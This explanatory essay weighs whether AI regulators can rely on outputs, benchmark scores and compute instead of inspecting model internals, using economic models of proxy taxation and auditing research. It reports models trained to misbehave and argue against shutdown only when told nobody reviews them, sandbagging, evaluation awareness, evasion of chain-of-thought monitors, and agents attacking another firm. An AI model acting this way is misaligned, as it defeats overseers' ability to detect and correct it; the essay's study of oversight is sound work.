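# Whether regulators can rely on observable signals instead of inspecting the internals of AI systems

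## What a regulator can observe without opening the model

Without opening the model, a regulator can observe the text or actions an AI system produces, its scores on standard tests, and the amount of computation used to train it. These signals are behavioural proxies. The system's internals are its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it handles an input), any objectives it has learned, and the data and procedure that produced it. Examining internals takes money and expertise, and developers resist it because it can expose trade secrets. Whether regulators can do without it depends on how much they would miss by relying on behavioural proxies.

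Two language models could have the same training compute, the same benchmark scores and the same kind of output in every sample an examiner draws, even though one has learned an objective that shows only in rare conditions. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs much like this. They fine-tuned five versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, training them further on a modest set of examples so that they misbehaved only when their standing instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One version left obvious dangers out of its advice, another endorsed faulty reasoning, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control model that came from the same base and always behaved well. The team then tried ten attacks on all ten models and drew 100 answers per attack from each.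 The attacks either supplied the opening words of a reply or recast the model as a character other than an assistant. The bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls.

With access to the weights, the team could tell the models with hidden bad behaviours apart from their controls. They trained each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of its parameters. For all five behaviours, the model that already had the hidden behaviour adopted it more fully than its control did.

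The experiment falls short of the imagined case in a few ways. The researchers planted a habit, which is less than a learned objective. They did not compare benchmark scores. The altered models also trained on about 7,200 examples each, against 3,600 for the controls, so their compute matches only in the base model they share. And an examiner who thought of writing "no one reviews these answers" into the prompt would probably have found the misbehaviour from outputs alone. The method that worked needs examples of the behaviour the auditor already suspects, and nobody has yet established how often it raises false alarms or misses the behaviour.

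### What the outside signals stand for

Outputs are what a system produces in response to inputs, and a regulator can sample them as evidence of harm. They are strong evidence when the harm is a property of the outputs themselves, such as a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. In the simulations in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), extra queries improved an auditor's estimate of this gap a good deal, while access to the classifier's inner layers improved it very little. Outputs are weaker evidence of a hidden objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an observer cannot infer a system's choices in new conditions from its behaviour in familiar ones without assuming some relation between the goal that training rewarded and the goal that the system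 took on. With such an assumption, the observer may be able to put bounds on those choices, though the bounds could be wide.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score stands for capability, meaning what a system could do if asked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats capability as what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Trust in a benchmark therefore has to come from patterns of scores. Several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should agree with one another more than with tests of something else. A high score on a sound benchmark shows that the system can do the tasks, unless it had seen the answers. A low score is weaker evidence, because it may reflect inability, clumsy prompting or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *What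 Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes behavioural evaluation as giving a lower bound on capability, but no upper bound unless the system under test cooperates.

Compute use is the number of arithmetical operations that go into a system, usually in training, and it serves as a proxy for scale. It is an input rather than a behaviour, but a regulator can also observe it without opening the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its advantages: accepted methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. The same report finds that it predicts risk poorly, partly because it ignores how people distribute and use a model, and would use it at most as an easy first filter. Training compute can also miss scale that moves from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives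 the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length while in use.

Harm, capability and scale are different, so a good measure of one does not make up for a bad measure of another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that thresholds for risk, capability and compute have different functions and cannot replace each other.

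### Levels of access

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to examine and modify weights and activations. Many levels of access fall between these two, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Auditors can therefore use white-box methods without the developer handing over its model.

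In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The evidence it produces can be attributed unambiguously to the system, the same test can be used on systems of different designs, and developers can keep their algorithms and data private. Cen and Alur acknowledge that querying a model cannot establish what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

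Those matters call for training records and internal documents, which fit neither class. Casper and colleagues call access to such material outside-the-box access, and include source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Papers classify access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts training data under white-box access, uses "grey-box" for deployment logs, and treats an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the work. A regulator who hears that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore learns little without a list of what the auditor saw.

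The written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models now produce before they answer is the hardest item to classify. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. It is a form of output, but its value to a regulator depends on whether it reflects what happens inside the model, which requires separate evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight reasoning models and found that neither inspecting the internals nor monitoring the reasoning was always more informative. On a task about security vulnerabilities, there were signs of an internal representation that influenced the model, but a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common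 outcome. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell changed answers from unchanged ones, while seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

Developers have published too little to settle how far regulators can trust a model's chain of thought. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that models of that class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors.

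### Two regulators

Regulators have a reason to intervene when a decision harms people who had no part in it, which economists call an externality. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the example of one firm's AI agents damaging another firm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026. In Pinter's model, each investor in AI capacity treats the risk of an economy-wide loss as given, even though the agents that investors collectively finance raise that risk. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the decision-maker an amount equal to the harm done to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents taxes that work this way as one possible complement to other regulation of AI. To set the right tax, however, the authority must know how large the harm is.

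Write *x* for the observable signals, *θ* (theta) for the internals, and *H*(*x*, *θ*) for the harm that a system with those signals and internals does to others. The models in the opening case share *x* and differ in *θ*. Now imagine two regulators with the same aims. The outside regulator sets policy on *x* alone, so whatever it decides for one system it must decide for every system that looks the same. The inspecting regulator sets policy on *x* and *θ* together. A policy may be a licence, a tax or a condition of use, and its social value is the benefit that AI systems bring under it minus the harm they do. The substitution gap is the difference between the best that each regulator can achieve:

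substitution gap = value of the best policy on (*x*, *θ*) − value of the best policy on *x*

Suppose ten systems have identical *x*. Each brings benefits of 10, but one also does harm of 60, while the other nine do none. The outside regulator can license all ten, for a social value of 100 − 60 = 40, or none, for zero, so it licenses them all. This value of 40 is the second best, the most the regulator can reach with the information and instruments it has. The inspecting regulator licenses only the nine harmless systems and reaches 90, which is the first best, the outcome reachable with full information. The gap is 50.

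If the tenth system's harm were 8, the gap would disappear. The systems would still differ, but a regulator who knew everything would license all ten anyway. Hidden differences therefore matter for policy only when knowing them would change a decision. The two economic conditions that favour proxies both limit such cases. One is separability, which means that the harm from one more unit of an observable activity does not depend on *θ*. The other is limited heterogeneity, which means that systems with the same *x* do similar harm.

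A tax has the same problem as a licence. If a unit of activity does harm of 2 in one system and 8 in another that looks identical from outside, the Pigouvian taxes are 2 and 8, but a regulator who cannot tell the systems apart can set only one rate. When the two kinds of system are equally common and respond equally to price, the best single rate is 5, which makes the safer system run too little and the more dangerous one too much. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) models a similar problem in income taxation, where an AI agent makes economic choices for a person by a rule that the government cannot see. Two economies can have identical tax statistics while the same reform affects welfare differently. Observing how far the rule departs from the person's preferences identifies the welfare effect of a small reform, and bounds on that departure give bounds on the effect, so even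 partial inspection can be useful.

Real inspections have a cost and give only an imperfect reading of *θ*. In the earlier example of ten systems with a harm of 60, suppose inspection catches the harmful system 70% of the time, wrongly rejects one of the nine good ones, and costs 1 per system. The eight good systems that pass bring a benefit of 80, the harmful one causes an expected net loss of 15, and the inspections cost 10. The total is 55, which is 15 more than the outside regulator achieves. Perfect inspection at no cost would have gained 50. If inspection cost 3 per system, the total would fall to 35, and the regulator would do better not to inspect.

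In 2026, outside investigators still get an incomplete view of AI companies and their systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face attack consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and judge the upper two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

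### How a proxy can fail

A proxy may predict harm badly even when the test runs as intended and nobody games it. More testing of the same kind then measures the wrong thing more precisely. A regulator can judge a proxy's validity by checking whether its scores agree with other measures of the same capability and whether they predict what happens in use. Evidence of this kind is often missing. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, of 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

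A valid test may also sample too little. If a trigger for bad behaviour appears in one test prompt in 10,000, an examiner who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. The same trigger may be common in public use. Srivastava (2026) analyses this mismatch in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and shows that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk while the expected number of encounters with the trigger (queries multiplied by trigger probability, or 0.1 in this example) stays small. This evidence is largely mathematical. A larger sample helps, as does any knowledge of where to look.

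The remaining possibility is that the developer or the model changes behaviour because of the test. A developer can train a model towards a known benchmark or answer an auditor's query with the response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues simulated the second tactic and found that an auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting it, however many queries the auditor made. A model may also be able to tell that it is under test, which is called evaluation awareness. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that the model's response then depends partly on a hidden variable that indicates a test, while the evaluator sees only the input and the response. As a statistical consequence, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, no rule for judging test results can separate two hypotheses about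 a model's internals that give the same distribution of results. Such theory establishes that the problem can arise, but finding out how often it does requires records of what developers have done and experiments that vary the signs of being tested.

A model can fail in more than one of these ways, and the remedy depends on which. The models that Kane and colleagues trained misbehaved when told that no one would look. An examiner can treat that as a gap in sampling and add that statement to the test prompts. If a later model used subtler cues to detect whether anyone was watching, adding prompts would help only as long as the examiner could reproduce those cues.

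## Economic models of regulating through a proxy

Governments often tax something they can measure instead of the harm they care about, for example petrol instead of exhaust fumes. Economists call this indirect regulation. *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, by Sheshinski and Green, starts from a known result: when one person's consumption harms others, the full optimum generally requires a different tax rate for each person. A government that cannot do this, perhaps because of the cost, has to settle for a second-best policy. How much it loses depends on how harm varies with the observable signals *x* and the internals *θ*. The standard models assume that the authority measures its proxy accurately and that nobody games it, and both assumptions favour a regulator who relies on observable signals.

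### When one price suits every developer

Separable harm splits into two parts, one that depends only on the observable activity and another that depends only on the internals:

*H*(*x*, *θ*) = *g*(*x*) + *k*(*θ*)

One more unit of *x* adds *g*′(*x*), the slope of *g*, to the harm from any system. Society gains from extra units until the benefit of the next one equals the harm it adds. A developer charged *g*′(*x*) for each extra unit stops at the same point out of self-interest. The same price schedule therefore leads every developer to the right *x*, and the regulator does not need to know what any of them gains from the activity. If *g* is a straight line, the schedule is a single rate.

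Data centres' electricity use comes close to this case. The cost to their neighbours depends on how much power they draw, which utilities already meter, and hardly at all on what the models inside have learned. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of AEP Ohio, a utility that told residential customers to expect bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The regulator still has to choose the right *x*. Some of the cost comes from capacity that utilities build for data centres but that goes unused. A tax on electricity consumed would miss that part, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand.

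The internals still matter in the separable case, because a price on *x* does not account for the harm *k*(*θ*). Suppose a developer gains 10*x* − *x*²/2 from *x* units of activity, and each unit causes harm of 4. At a price of 4, the developer chooses 6 units. The benefit is 42 and the harm from the activity is 24, which leaves 18. If *k*(*θ*) is 12, the system is still worth having. If *k*(*θ*) is 30, society would be better off without the system, but the developer still enters the market because it keeps 18 after paying the price on its activity.

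An entry fee helps only a little. If half of all systems have a *k* of 2 and half a *k* of 30, and the outside regulator charges each the average, 16, both kinds still enter. One of each brings a combined net value of (18 − 2) + (18 − 30) = 4. An inspecting regulator would admit only the safer one, for a net value of 16.

A price on *x* also gives developers no reason to improve *θ*. If safety work costing 3 would cut *k* from 12 to zero, society would gain a net 9, but the developer's tax bill would stay the same. Economists treat this as a problem of hidden effort and model it separately.

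Tax theorists also use "weak separability" for a different condition, that how much people work does not affect how they choose among goods. *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015) shows that a flat corrective tax is optimal when preferences meet this condition and marginal harm is the same for everyone.

### When harm per unit varies

Now let harm be *θx*, where *x* might be the hours that an AI agent runs and *θ* the average damage it does to outsiders per hour. The value of *θ* depends on what the agent has learned, and the right price for an hour is *θ*.

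To find the cost of charging everyone the same rate *t*, suppose that the benefit of one more hour falls in a straight line, from *a* for the first hour down by *b* for each further hour. A developer who pays *t* runs the agent for (*a* − *t*)/*b* hours. The ideal is (*a* − *θ*)/*b*, so the developer misses it by (*θ* − *t*)/*b* hours. The value lost is a triangle with that base and with height *θ* − *t*, the gap between the true harm and the charge. Its area is

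loss = (*θ* − *t*)²/2*b*

The best flat rate makes the average of these squared gaps as small as possible, and the number that does so is the average *θ*. What remains is the variance of *θ*, its average squared distance from the mean, divided by 2*b*:

average loss = Var(*θ*)/2*b*

In the earlier example, two equally common systems had harms of 2 and 8. If those harms are per hour, *a* is 10 and *b* is 1, the safer system should ideally run for 8 hours and the more dangerous one for 2, for an average net value of 17. A flat rate of 5 makes both run for 5 hours. The safer system then brings a net value of 27.5 and the other a net loss of 2.5, for an average of 12.5. The loss compared with the ideal is 4.5, which matches the formula (a variance of 9, divided by 2). With no charge, both would run for 10 hours and the average net value would be zero. The flat rate therefore achieves 12.5/17,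 or about 74%, of the gain possible with perfect information, without distinguishing between the two systems.

Because the gaps are squared, the loss grows faster than the differences in harm. If the harms were 3.5 and 6.5, half as far apart, the loss would be a quarter as large. The loss is also small when *b* is large, because developers then hardly respond to a price, and even the right price would achieve little.

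If some developers respond to price more than others, the best flat rate gives them more weight. The economist Peter Diamond published this rule in 1973, and Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, derives it by treating regulation as a weighted regression. The regulator picks the use pattern closest to the ideal from those its instruments can produce, weighting each squared deviation according to how much value it destroys. In the example with harms of 2 and 8, suppose the developer of the more dangerous system cuts its hours three times as much as the other developer for a given rise in price. The best rate is then a quarter of 2 plus three quarters of 8, or 6.5.

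A regulator who can see each developer's total use can also let the rate rise or fall with *x*. This helps if heavy users tend to be more or less harmful than light ones, because use then carries some information about *θ*. Under a flat rate, the loss corresponds to the whole (weighted) variance of harm, and the best variable rate recovers at most the part that demand explains. Kang applied this to a tax on miles driven, using pollution from Californian cars between 1998 and 2008. Letting the rate vary with mileage reduced the loss that remained under the best flat rate by 9.5% in an average year. Most of the relevant variation in harm was between drivers who wanted to drive similar distances.

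Prices also work poorly when the people who most want a good do the most harm with it. Under any price schedule, people who want more of a good buy at least as much of it as people who want less, so a regulator cannot use prices to make the keenest users consume less than everyone else. Kang shows that a ceiling on everyone's use can then be the best policy. If the expected harm is high enough, the best policy is a ban.

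In Kang's model, no menu of quantities and payments that a regulator could offer would induce users to reveal how much harm they do to others, even if they know. Two developers who gain equally from an activity would choose the same item from any menu, even if one does more harm, because the harm falls on someone else. Liability for damage could lead them to choose differently, because they would then bear part of the harm.

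### Compute and test scores as labels

So far, *x* has been the activity that the regulator prices. A proxy can also serve as a label that sorts systems into classes with different charges or duties. For example, a compute threshold can determine which developers face extra requirements. With a label, the regulator charges for the use of each system at a rate that depends on its class.

The triangle formula covers this too. For each system the loss is the squared gap between its true harm per unit and its charge, divided by 2*b*. If all systems pay the same rate, the best rate is the overall average and the average loss is the total variance of harm over 2*b*. If the rate can depend on the label, the best rates are the predictions from an ordinary regression of harm on the label, because such a regression minimises the same squared gaps. The loss is then the variance that the regression leaves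 unexplained, over 2*b*. The share of the possible improvement that the label achieves is

1 − (unexplained variance / total variance) = *R*²

*R*², the usual measure of how well a regression fits, runs from 0 to 1. The term 2*b* cancels, so a regulator can calculate this share without knowing how strongly developers respond to prices. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) established the result for markets with many related products.

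This example has four equally common types of AI system, one for each combination of low or high training compute and safe or unsafe internals. The regulator sees only the compute. The table gives the harm per unit of use under three assumptions.

| | Low compute, safe | Low compute, unsafe | High compute, safe | High compute, unsafe | Best rates (low, high) | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
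| Compute matters most | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 2, 8 | 0.9 |
| Effects of compute cancel | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Safety matters most | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 5, 6 | about 0.015 |

When compute matters most, the average harm is 5 and the squared differences from that average add up to 40. Rates of 2 and 8 are within 1 of every system's true harm, so the squared differences fall to 4 and *R*² is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. A regulator who charged by compute would therefore achieve 90% of the improvement over a flat rate that full inspection could bring.

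In the middle row, high compute raises the harm of a safe system by 2 and lowers the harm of an unsafe one by 2. Compute affects every system, but average harm is 5 in both classes, so the regulator has no reason to charge them differently based on the label.

The bottom row shows that separability is not enough for a charge on compute to work well. High compute adds 1 to harm and unsafe internals add 8, regardless of the other factor, so harm is additive as in the formula *g*(*x*) + *k*(*θ*). Yet charging by compute reduces the sum of squared gaps only from 65 to 64. Separability guarantees only that a surcharge of 1 on high compute gives developers the right incentive when they choose between low and high compute. How much each system should run depends on the whole harm per unit, including the 8 that the regulator cannot see. This is the entry problem again, applied to every unit of use.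 A regulator relying on compute alone can get the amount of use roughly right only if systems with the same compute do similar harm.

The *R*² result holds exactly only under conditions that Jacobsen and colleagues set out in their 2018 working paper. Each product's harm per unit must not change with the tax, and demand must be linear in prices over the relevant range. The errors in the charges must be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to each product's own price, and close substitutes must not have more similar errors than other pairs of products. The model also assumes a competitive market with no other market failure, and it leaves out new products and technical change.

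If only the condition on own-price responses fails, the regulator can give the more responsive products more weight in the regression. Substitution patterns are harder to deal with, though the direction of the bias is sometimes clear. If customers switch mainly between AI models of similar scale, a charge based on compute moves few of them, because the alternatives carry nearly the same charge. *R*² then overstates what the charge achieves. If customers switch mainly between systems for which the proxy's errors in measuring harm are similar, *R*² understates what the charge achieves. Both patterns may occur in one market and their biases partly cancel, as they may for cars.

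Random errors in measuring harm also lower *R*². If half the variance in the estimates of harm is noise, a proxy whose true *R*² is 0.6 will appear to have an *R*² of 0.3. Estimates of harm from AI are rough, so a weak correlation between compute and measured harm does not by itself show that compute is a poor proxy.

### What happened with cars

Jacobsen and colleagues applied their method to American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax each car model according to the fuel it uses per mile. A car's lifetime carbon emissions also depend on how many miles it runs before being scrapped, which the rules ignore. Lifetime mileage therefore corresponds to *θ*, because it multiplies the observable quantity. Using Californian inspection records, they estimated average lifetime emissions for each model and regressed them on its fuel consumption, with an *R*² of 0.29 in their main illustration.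 They conclude that rules that ignore longevity recover only about a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that accounts for both fuel consumption and longevity. The finding held when they allowed similar cars to be closer substitutes.

The same rules have another defect that matters much less. They relied on a test procedure from 1978, although the government had introduced a more accurate one for consumer labels in 2008. Switching to the newer test changed a vehicle's estimated lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average, and by as much as $4,250. But regressing the new ratings on the old gave an *R*² above 0.97. The old test's errors were similar for every car, so a regulator who knows about the bias can remove most of it with a simple adjustment, though one who took the old ratings at face value could still do considerable damage.

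Finer sorting does not always solve the problem either. In an electricity market in the eastern United States, the researchers compared tariffs with a price that follows the cost of generation hour by hour. Charging different rates for peak and off-peak hours achieved 4% of the gain that hourly pricing would bring over a flat rate. A schedule with a separate rate for every combination of hour, weekday and month achieved 43%. Much of the variation in cost was between hours that had the same rate even under this schedule.

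In a 1999 working paper, Fullerton and West study a closer parallel to the choice between proxies and inspection. They explain that governments could not tax each car's emissions directly because the measurements would have to be cheap and reliable, resist tampering by the owner, and respect legal limits on searching private vehicles. Governments can instead tax fuel and features of the car that affect emissions. Anyone who wants to inspect an AI developer's models faces obstacles similar to those of measuring each car's emissions.

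Fullerton and West (2002), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, prove that if drivers are identical, uniform taxes on petrol and engine size, together with a subsidy for pollution-control equipment, are as efficient as an emissions tax. Total emissions are miles driven multiplied by emissions per mile. If everyone drives the same distance, the government can calculate how much a larger engine adds to a car's yearly emissions and charge for exactly that amount.

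Flat tax rates are inefficient when drivers differ. An engine that emits one extra gram per mile adds 5,000 grams a year for someone who drives 5,000 miles and 20,000 grams for someone who drives 20,000, so no single tax on engine size is right for both. Taxes can still be efficient if the petrol tax varies with the vehicle or the vehicle tax varies with mileage. The government then does not need to measure emissions directly, but it has to combine its proxies for each driver. Similarly, an AI regulator might do better with a charge that depends jointly on a model's capability and its number of users than with a flat charge on each.

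To estimate how much flat rates lose, Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, simulated taxes on 1,261 individuals and their cars from a 1994 American spending survey. They matched each car with one in Californian data that recorded engine size, fuel efficiency and emissions per mile. The best combination of flat-rate taxes on petrol, engine size and vehicle age achieved 71% of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, compared with 62% for a petrol tax alone. The results held when they varied how readily people substitute between goods.

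These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the proxies work. Emissions per mile came from a matching car, so they leave out differences in how people drive. The 1999 paper cites a finding that aggressive driving can raise a car's carbon monoxide emissions almost twentyfold. Unlike a tax on engine size, a tax on actual emissions would discourage such driving.

The 71% also can't be compared directly with the quarter to a third that Jacobsen and colleagues found. Fullerton and West measure the improvement over having no tax, while Jacobsen and colleagues measure the improvement over a flat tax that is already right on average. In the example with harms of 2 and 8, a flat rate scores 74% by the first standard and zero by the second. The higher figures are a good argument for regulating through proxies when the alternative is to do nothing. For a regulator who already has a sensible flat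 policy and is deciding whether to inspect, the relevant figure is the share of the remaining variation that the proxy explains.

### Applying the models to AI

The models are useful for AI mainly because they tie the case for inspection to particular decisions and harms. If harm depends on how much electricity a system draws, a meter is probably enough. But a hidden objective can do more damage in a system that is more capable and more widely used. Harm then depends on the objective multiplied by these observable signals, so charging every system at the same rate for the signals works poorly if objectives vary much.

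A regulator could also copy the procedure that Jacobsen and colleagues used for cars. It would inspect a sample of systems closely, estimate the harm from each, and see how well the proxies predict it. The loss that remains when using the proxies is the most that further inspection could be worth. In the example with harms of 2 and 8, the loss under a flat rate is 4.5 per system. A proxy with an *R*² of 0.29 would reduce this to about 3.2, so even perfect inspection of every system would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 3.2 per system. The method requires a fair number of systems to compare and a credible measure of harm. The evidence linking compute to risk is much thinner than the emissions data for cars.

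When catastrophes are rare, the variance formula can fail and the data can mislead. If 1,000 systems have the same benefits as before, but 999 do no harm and one does harm of 1,000 per hour, the average harm is 1 per hour. The outside regulator therefore charges 1 per hour, and every system runs for 9 hours, including the dangerous one. The variance formula puts the loss at about 500 per system, which is absurd, since no system can be worth more than 50. The error arises because the formula sets the dangerous system's ideal running time at minus 990 hours, when the lowest possible figure is zero. The true loss is about 9.5 per system. A regulator who inspected half the systems would have an even chance of missing the dangerous one, and would then estimate both the average harm and its variance as zero.

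In this example, the outside regulator achieves about 81% of the ideal result on average, but it does so by allowing harm of 9,000 and offsetting it against the benefits from everyone else. That may be acceptable if money can repair the damage. If the harm is irreversible, the regulator also loses the chance to learn that its rate was too low and raise it. The case for inspection, or for a ban until inspection, can then rest on the single worst system, however well the proxy predicts harm among the others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* raises a related doubt, suggesting that taxation may be entirely unsuitable for harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

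The small number of frontier developers makes the economic models harder to apply but inspection more practical. The models assume competitive markets, and Jacobsen and colleagues warn that their method would need changes where firms have market power, because the firms' mark-ups would shift with the policy. A regression on half a dozen developers would also provide very little information. However, an AI regulator could send inspectors to every leading developer, while a regulator of cars has to deal with millions of vehicles and owners. The cost of inspection is the main reason for taxing petrol instead of exhaust fumes, but it is a weaker argument for using a proxy when there are so few places to inspect and each system has so many users.

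Subsidies for visible safety measures have a problem that Fullerton and West noticed with vehicle pollution-control equipment. If drivers do not benefit from the equipment themselves, they will install it only if the government pays its full cost, and even then they are indifferent to having it. The same would apply to an AI safeguard that brings the developer no customers and no protection from liability. Requiring the safeguard would be more dependable than subsidizing it, provided the regulator can check that it works.

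The hardest problem is that nobody knows the harm function. The formulas for the best flat rate require the average harm, and those for the loss require its variance and its relation to demand. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, finds that for activities that harm others, a regulator that knows only the average harm and wants the best worst-case guarantee should set a ceiling on quantity and no tax. A tax drives out the users who value the activity least. If those users also do the least harm, the tax eliminates their benefits but leaves most of the harm in place. A ceiling limits the heaviest users, however much harm they do. When each user takes either one unit or none, the choice is between a ban and no intervention.

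This result requires both that harm per unit differ between users and that the regulator not know how it varies with demand. If every user does the same harm per unit, the ordinary Pigouvian tax is right, and if the regulator knows how harm varies with demand, a tax that varies with quantity usually does better than a ceiling. Knowing only whether harm rises or falls with demand can be enough to justify a flat tax. So if an AI regulator learned from a few inspections that the heaviest users of compute tend to be the more careful developers, it would have a reason to prefer a charge to a cap, even without precisely measuring the harm from any one system.

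Kang's worst-case standard is open to dispute because it can base policy on an unlikely pattern of harm. It also requires information that AI regulators lack. The regulator in the model knows the average harm per unit, and a regulator using this reasoning to cap compute would need an estimate of it. For frontier AI, such estimates depend heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

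## Models in which developers hide information or effort

A tax on observable activity gives a developer no reason to do safety work that doesn't change that activity. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. In a hidden information problem, the developer knows from the start that its system is dangerous and the regulator does not. In both cases, developers decide what to do and what to show with the regulator's rule in mind. A signal that reliably predicted harm before the rule existed may therefore stop predicting it afterwards.

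### When another signal is worth having

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows when an additional signal helps with hidden action. In his model, an owner pays a manager whose effort the owner cannot see, and profit depends partly on effort and partly on luck. According to his informativeness principle, pay should also depend on a second signal unless profit is a sufficient statistic for effort, meaning that the second signal adds no information about effort beyond what profit provides.

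Write *x* for the signals the regulator already has, *y* for a new one and *e* for effort. The existing signals are sufficient when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *e*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *e*)

Effort appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*. So once *x* is known, the probability of any given *y* does not depend on effort.

For AI, *x* is the set of outside signals, *y* is what an inspector finds and *e* is the developer's work on safety. The test compares careful and careless developers whose systems look the same from outside. If an inspector would make each finding equally often in both groups, inspection adds nothing. Otherwise, it has some value, even when the inspector's methods are unreliable.

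Suppose a careful developer's system passes an outside test 90% of the time and a careless developer's passes 60% of the time. The careful developer is then 1.5 times as likely to pass. An inspector who already knows the system passed learns nothing more about effort by reading the developer's log of the test, which contains a few random clerical errors. The log depends only on the result and those errors, so the ratio stays at 1.5 whatever the log contains.

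Suppose the inspector also uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Among systems that pass, the probe gives a clean reading for 80% of those from careful developers and 40% of those from careless ones. A careful developer's system then has a 0.72 probability of passing with a clean reading, compared with 0.24 for a careless developer's, a ratio of 3. The probabilities of passing with a bad reading are 0.18 and 0.36, a ratio of one half. Although the probe is often wrong, a bad reading can therefore make a pass evidence of carelessness.

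The principle establishes only that such a signal has positive value, which may not cover the cost of inspection. The principle also depends on the manager's dislike of risk. If a developer were indifferent to risk and rich enough to pay for any damage, the regulator could charge it for all the harm it caused and let it make the safety decisions. Inspection would then add nothing to the developer's incentives, provided that the regulator could observe the harm and trace it to its source. This approach doesn't work for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

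### Effort moves to what the regulator measures

Safety work consists of several tasks, and a regulator may be able to measure only some of them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when tasks compete for the same person's time or attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others.

Imagine a developer whose staff can either train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which a benchmark measures, or search for hidden objectives, which no outside test measures. Even without regulation, the developer gains 3 from each unit of either kind of work. The cost of *m* units of measured work and *u* units of unmeasured work is *m*²/2 + *u*²/2 + *mu*/2, where the last term reflects the competition for staff. The developer therefore does 2 units of each. If the regulator adds a reward of 2 per unit of measured work,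 that work rises to about 4.7 units and the search for hidden objectives falls to about 0.7.

The developer now does 5.3 units of safety work in total instead of 4, and its benchmark results improve. But if society gains 3 from each unit of measured work and 10 from each unit of unmeasured work, the total benefit falls from 26 to 20.7. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a weak reward for the measured task, or none, may be best in such cases. The result reverses if work on one task makes the other easier, because rewarding either task then increases work on both.

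A regulator that can ignore a benchmark is never worse off for having it. The harm comes from rewarding the score so strongly that developers neglect the task it doesn't measure. Inspection can help by letting the regulator reward that task too, which makes it safer to reward the measured one.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a vendor that sells an AI system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to reduce the risk of harm. The customer buys only if auditability reaches a fixed minimum, then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator penalises the vendor for harm only when there is evidence.

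In this model, the vendor always stops at the minimum auditability because going further would cost money and make penalties more likely. The vendor also does too little to reduce harm when a penalty is unlikely. Burnat and Davidson call this combination proxy compliance.

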